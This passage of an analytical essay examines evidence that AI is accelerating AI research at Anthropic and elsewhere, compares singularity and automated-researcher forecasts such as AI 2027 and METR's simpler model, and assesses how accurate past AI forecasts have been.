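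METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The estimate is based largely on AECI, Anthropic's composite score, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gave a ratio of 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

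METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is twice as fast as before, removing AI's share of the increase would leave a pace 1.2 times the old one. AI therefore makes the laboratory about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2), close to the 1.77 from Kwa's calculation. This agreement is limited evidence for either figure, because the first depends on a guess about AI's share and the second on a guess about how much time researchers used to spend coding.

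Readers can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted so much of the report. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but dprkay points to other possible causes. Two of the eleven Anthropic researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, and one of them called it the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation based on a non-AI factor that Anthropic redacted. The late adoption of large-scale reinforcement learning, which nostalgebraist proposed, might also explain part of the acceleration. METR agrees that non-AI factors probably influenced the initial speed-up in late 2025.

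The factor of two matters in practice because Anthropic uses it as a safety threshold. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic counts progress as dramatically accelerated when capabilities improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic said before its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, but Cotra thinks it already has.

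In August, Anthropic told the public that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just under 2 and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators, but the uncertainty is too large to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

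Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress in October 2026, according to Decrypt's "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

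In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International. This account differs from the October report's. Something may have changed in the few weeks between them, or Kavukcuoglu may have been using a looser standard.

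Both statements could also be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory needs growing research effort just to keep its index rising in a straight line, and AI may now be supplying much of that effort. A steady rise shows that AI hasn't lifted the laboratory's pace above the old trend, but not what the pace would have been without AI. To find out, DeepMind would have to compare similar projects with and without AI help, and METR's experience suggests that researchers might refuse to do the projects without it.

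### Whether the pace is still rising

Anthropic's doubled pace shows that the laboratory has sped up, but a single speed-up would be expected both early in a hyperbola and after a one-time change. The next year of scores should help distinguish the two. METR's line for Anthropic since October 2025 rises by 29 AECI points a year. That pace could stay constant, or it could double with every 29 points gained, as it might if last year's doubling were part of a hyperbola.

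| Months from the start | Points gained at a constant pace | Points gained if the pace doubles every 29 points |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 6 | 15 | 18 |
| 9 | 22 | 31 |
| 12 | 29 | 49 |
| 17.3 | 42 | infinite |

The two projections differ by about three points after six months, roughly the uncertainty in a single ECI score, and by 20 points after a year. Anthropic's internal models gained 10.5 points between August and November 2026, compared with about 7 at a constant pace. An error of three points in one score would remove almost all of that difference, so it is too early to say that the pace is still rising.

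A further rise would also have to come from better AI to count as evidence for the loop. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year. Under Greenblatt's formula, that raises research input 1.6-fold a year even if AI doesn't improve, and hiring raises it further. An AI company can therefore make faster progress for several years by spending more, and its capability scores alone would look much the same as if its models were improving themselves.

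Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. But Anthropic's AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although the company's researchers described "signs of life". If AI begins to make such contributions, each new model could take over work that now limits the pace of research. If it only gets better at the engineering it already does, further gains will shrink as engineering takes up less of researchers' time.

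Measuring the same laboratory repeatedly could distinguish between these possibilities. METR would need to estimate how much each successive model speeds up research, controlling for hiring and computing power, and compare that with the rise in capability. OpenAI and Google have begun to publish some of the necessary data. Anthropic, which has the strongest evidence of acceleration, has withheld most of its data, saying it could help other developers go faster.

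## Forecasts of a singularity and how past forecasts have fared

Forecasting a singularity from the current pace of AI also requires assumptions about which curve progress will follow and what will happen once AI can do AI research. The table shows what each position in the dispute implies for Good's intelligence explosion.

| Stance | Intelligence explosion | Premise still needed |
|---|---|---|
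| Component limits | Excluded, if the argument succeeds | AI research depends on a task that no model can do, even with tools, notes and redesign |
| S-curve | Allowed | For an explosion, the ceiling must be above the level at which AI can take over AI research; to exclude one, it must be below |
| Exponential | Allowed | AI reaches that level, and each improvement then makes the next one come faster |
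| Hyperbolic | Follows, if the curve describes the right quantity | The quantity measures the ability to improve AI, and growth stays on the curve for long enough |

Exponential growth can't produce a singularity by itself, but it can be used to estimate when AI will reach a given threshold. Suppose AI could take over AI research once its 50% time horizon reached one working year, or 2,000 hours. Starting from a horizon of one working week in November 2026, that would take 5.6 doublings. AI would reach the threshold in mid-2028 if each doubling took 3.6 months, or in early 2030 if each took seven. If the threshold were ten working years instead, the earlier date would be only a year later.

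What happens after the threshold depends on the returns to research. Most current forecasts therefore combine a date for automated research with a guess about what follows, and people can agree on one while disagreeing completely on the other.

### The AI Futures Project's moving dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts a series of milestones. An Automated Coder is AI good enough at coding that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for it. A Superhuman AI Researcher is roughly AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

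The group's forecasts have moved both later and earlier. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) treated 2027 as the most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), though their median dates were somewhat later. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier models had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

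The December model relied on METR's time horizons, which made it very sensitive to the assumed curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing one of the model's 33 parameters could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter controls whether the time horizon grows exponentially or superexponentially, with each doubling taking less progress than the last. METR noted in January that there is little data on this parameter.

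In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that depends less on this choice. It uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If U is today's uplift, U* is the uplift that an Automated Coder would give and D is the doubling time, then

months remaining = D·log₂((U* − 1)/(U − 1))

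Kokotajlo's median estimates were U = 2, U* = 20 and D = 5 months, which give 21 months, or May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from surveys of Anthropic's staff, the date is November 2027. The model is an ordinary exponential with a threshold, so it does not reach infinity at any finite date.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, company revenue and time horizons, gave nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs for all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs.

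The latest forecast moved much further. In November's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their estimates of the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

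| Method | What it assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| AI's research judgement | Recent progress continues in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Speed-ups reported by staff | Exponential growth | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's tasks at each level of automation | The recent trend continues | Late 2027 |
| Extra speed-up per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | The gain per point grows in a straight line | July or December 2027 |
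| Full model, keeping only runs that match November's estimated speed-up | AI accelerates its own development | February 2027 |

Four of the five methods leave out the feedback loop, so most of these dates don't depend on a hyperbola. However, they rely on a little evidence from one company. The biggest influence was METR's report on Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI now makes progress 1.7 times as fast. METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's overall pace were only 1.3 times the old one. In that case, if AI were still responsible for 80% of the increase, it would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.2, which is no more than Lifland and colleagues used for May in one version of their forecast.

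The estimate also changed fast. In August, AI's contribution to the speed of research was well behind the schedule in *AI 2027*. By November, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead. In their August model, the probability of a speed-up this large by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's parameters. Either something unlikely happened, the model was wrong, or the estimate of 1.7 is too high. They revised the forecast, which is reasonable, but a date that depends on one uncertain measurement could move back just as quickly.

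### A forecast with no superexponential growth

METR's simpler model, from February 2026, has eight parameters and deliberately excludes superexponential growth in time horizons. It uses the same kind of equation for software efficiency as the models of AI research described earlier, and adds a formula for the share of research tasks that AI can do:

f = 1/(1 + e^(−v·(log(C·S) − log E)))

Here C is computing power and S is software efficiency, so C·S is effective computing power. E is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation increases as AI improves. The share of tasks automated, f, approaches 100% but never reaches it. People do the remaining tasks, so automation multiplies human labour by 1/(1 − f), which is 100 when f is 99%.

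METR assumed that AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026, that computing power would grow 2.6-fold a year until 2029, and that software efficiency was growing fivefold a year. Together, these rates increase effective computing power 13-fold a year. If AI starts at one-third of tasks and that rate stays constant, a rough calculation gives a year for reaching 99% that depends heavily on v.

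| 1/v | Growth in effective computing power needed | Year AI can do 99% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (METR's low end) | about 2,800-fold | 2029 |
| 2.85 (midpoint) | about 3.5 million-fold | 2031 |
| 4.2 (METR's high end) | about 4.4 billion-fold | 2034 |

In METR's full simulation, computing power grows more slowly after 2029, while automation speeds up software research. The median date is 2032. By 2035, most runs have 300 to 3,000 times as much research output as today, though software efficiency in the sample runs grows more slowly than an exponential. AI research could therefore change enormously without hyperbolic growth.

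Most of the extra output comes from computing power. At the midpoints of METR's ranges, multiplying research labour by 100 raises output only about 2.6-fold, because labour has a small exponent. If chip growth stalled, the model's result would be much less dramatic.

METR describes the parameter values as educated guesses and says the model took about 15 hours to build and write up. Testing the model on past data is impractical because AI automated very little research before 2025. METR nevertheless concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. That is a strong conclusion to draw from variations on one model, because people who expect later dates usually doubt the model's assumption that automation increases so smoothly with effective computing power.

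### Forecasters who expect slower change

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records on mostly geopolitical questions. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists and, if so, expected it in 2050. These figures imply roughly a 40% chance by 2050. The median superforecaster's date, on the same condition, was 2047.

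The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. That is much more demanding than automating AI research, so the 20-year gap between these forecasts and the AI Futures Project's partly reflects different definitions.

But the panel's forecasts were also too slow on a question that had the same definition for everyone. The median expert expected the longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 to be 3.4 hours, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. The experts didn't expect an eight-hour horizon until 2030. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 to seven months, it would take five to ten months to grow from Mythos Preview's figure to eight hours. METR's 80% figures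 are unreliable, but not enough to explain a difference of several years.

Other forecasters accept the rapid trend but dispute what follows from it. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns AI research. Concluding that a superhuman AI researcher would lead to AI that beats experts at everything requires a further assumption, because progress in other fields may depend on data that nobody can collect quickly. Someone who already expected AI to get stuck in those fields has no reason to change their mind based on this evidence.

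Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments, which a company has good reason to increase as its researchers become more productive. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, a formula by Ryan Greenblatt gives a 1.24-fold speed-up with no extra help from AI.

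The speed-ups that staff report may be too high as well. In informal polls at Anthropic, they reached 12-fold in October. According to Tadepalli, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the latest AI. Tadepalli converts this to a speed-up of about 1.3-fold. However, the researchers were comparing the latest models with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI, so this figure excludes any speed-up from GPT-5.2 itself.

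Between these positions, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slows development. He adds that small differences in acceleration can shift such dates a lot. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a bit less than a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, up from an earlier estimate of about 15%.

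### Did only the worried see it coming?

In an online discussion in February 2026, one commenter claimed that basically the only people who had predicted the current abilities of language models were those worried about a singularity. If true, this would be a reason to take their longer-term forecasts seriously. The claim can be checked because several forecasters recorded their predictions in advance.

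The most direct test comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, climate or nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 of its 172 questions whose answers are now known. Both groups gave low probabilities to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
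| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters and more worried about AI. In the original tournament, the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, compared with 0.38% for the superforecasters. This difference between the groups fits the commenter's claim.

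Comparing individual forecasters doesn't support the claim. The institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and their views of any long-term risk. The accuracy score also covers subjects such as climate technology, where participants expected too much progress, so it might hide a relationship that holds only for AI. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, so matching their accuracy required no view about a singularity.

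An earlier contest gave a similar result. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who works on AI safety, had professional forecasters predict benchmark scores for June 2022. They expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7%, and it was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and it was 67.5%. Progress was slower than they expected only on a test of how well image classifiers resist deliberate tampering. Steinhardt reported that the forecasters had predicted faster progress than he had, and he thought that he expected faster progress than the typical machine-learning researcher. The forecasters weren't chosen for their worries about AI, and they did better than Steinhardt, who had such worries.

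AI has progressed faster in mathematics than nearly all forecasters expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, equivalent to about a 6% chance each year for 15 years. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's models proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026.

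Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, had given such a result only a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He also forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, for the end of 2026, but AI had reached 94% by September. He says he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one because he didn't know whether the 2024 speed-up in progress would last, but progress stayed on the new trend.

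Cotra made nearly the same mistake in January 2026, when she predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. Extrapolations from the same five-hour starting point give quite different results depending on the period used to measure the doubling time.

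| Period used | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| Since 2024 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

The best figure reported in November, about 40 hours, is closest to the middle row. Cotra had meanwhile raised the forecast to more than 100 hours, which now looks too high, although METR has changed its tasks and newer models may have longer horizons. Cotra's predictions for 2025, scored on the blog Planned Obsolescence, had been somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

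The commenter was right that people who expected fast progress were usually closer to the truth. But many people who were worried about AI also underestimated its progress, and someone with no opinion about a singularity could have forecast it more accurately than they did by extending the most recent trend.

### AI 2027 against events

*AI 2027* is the easiest of the explosion forecasts to grade because it contains many numerical predictions for specific dates. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. With more data they raised this to 75%, and in August the group put it at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them.

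| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified (programming), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

The programming score was an early and clear miss. It rose 2.5 points from the prediction's starting point of 72%, instead of the expected 13. Forecasters outside the group also overestimated the score on this test. In a survey described in AI Digest's *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, 421 people made predictions around the start of 2025. They expected 88% by the end of the year, and the result was 81%. Overall, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the survey's combined forecasts were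 about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public attention to AI.

The time horizons in *AI 2027* are harder to grade because the line on its published chart, which GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 fell far short of, contained an error. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress was 66% as fast as that line predicted, but 104% as fast as in a central run of the model that was supposed to produce the line. The second comparison is a fair test of the model. However, readers in 2025 saw the erroneous line, and anyone who relied on it expected far too much progress.

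The scenario's political forecasts have been less accurate than its technological ones. It predicted that by mid-2026 China's government would merge the country's AI projects and make computing power a top priority, but the August update found no sign of this. It also predicted that its leading company would be secure against major criminal hacking groups by then. The update concludes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached that level, because neither is yet secure against current AI agents.

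The forecasters assigned all these grades themselves. They published the numbers and reported their misses, but they also chose the measures and dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the August evaluation. A percentage of the predicted pace is also a lenient score for a scenario whose most important events were still to come. At 75% of the pace, *AI 2027* would reach an Automated Coder in mid-2027, and its predictions for the months after that have not yet been tested.

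### Sceptics and company leaders

Few sceptics have published forecasts that anyone can score in the same way. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is an exception, and his record is mixed. In March 2022 he published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", eight months before ChatGPT came out. Todd reports that when the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt predicted rapid AI progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy". AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026.

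Marcus did better with his predictions for 2025, correctly saying that AGI would not arrive that year and that companies would hype AI agents that remained unreliable. But *AI 2027* also described the agents of 2025 as impressive in demonstrations and unreliable in practice, so the accuracy of his predictions doesn't favour Marcus's long-term view over Kokotajlo's.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad came true. The four failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Both men have warned about the dangers of superhuman AI, so people who worry about a singularity can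 also expect too much of AI.

Todd is more generous to company leaders. He estimates that what they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. That error is small for a forecast of the next coding model, but it matters more for a forecast of a singularity. If something expected in six months takes 18, the cause could be a constant delay of one year or a delay that triples every waiting time. An event forecast for ten years away would take 11 years in the first case and 30 in the second.

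### How much a good record proves

People remember the forecasters who were right, which makes their success look more impressive than it is. If 200 people each publish a scenario with a 1% chance of matching events by luck, there is an 87% chance that at least one will match. Kokotajlo became well known partly because his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like" held up well. Even that post had errors, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. The post dated American limits on chip exports to China about a year and a half too late, and it predicted a rise in AI-written propaganda that had not appeared by April 2025.

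Luck is a less convincing explanation for *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo already had his reputation when he helped write it. Progress has run at 70% to 90% of the pace this second forecast predicted, which is real evidence of skill at near-term forecasting.

Other selection effects are harder to remove. Questions about benchmarks can be scored within a few years, while questions about extinction or an intelligence explosion may take decades, so the scores so far come almost entirely from the easier kind. People who think AI will change everything also have more reason to write detailed forecasts than people who expect little to happen, who can be right without leaving a record. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, but this got much less attention than the surprises in mathematics.

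Even a perfect record of forecasting benchmarks would be weak evidence about whether an intelligence explosion will happen. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates the direction AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. Benchmark forecasts test the direction and the recent speed, but not whether AI that can do research will improve itself faster and faster.

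Suppose someone initially gives equal odds to slow progress, a fast exponential, and a fast exponential that ends in an explosion. If the results of 2026 are, say, six times as likely under either kind of fast progress as under slow progress, the chance of slow progress falls from 33% to 8%, and each of the others rises to 46%. An explosion has become more likely, but only because slow progress has become less likely. The odds between an explosion and a plain exponential stay even until the two predict different results, which can take a long time. World population, for example, stayed ahead of von Foerster's hyperbola for more than 30 years.
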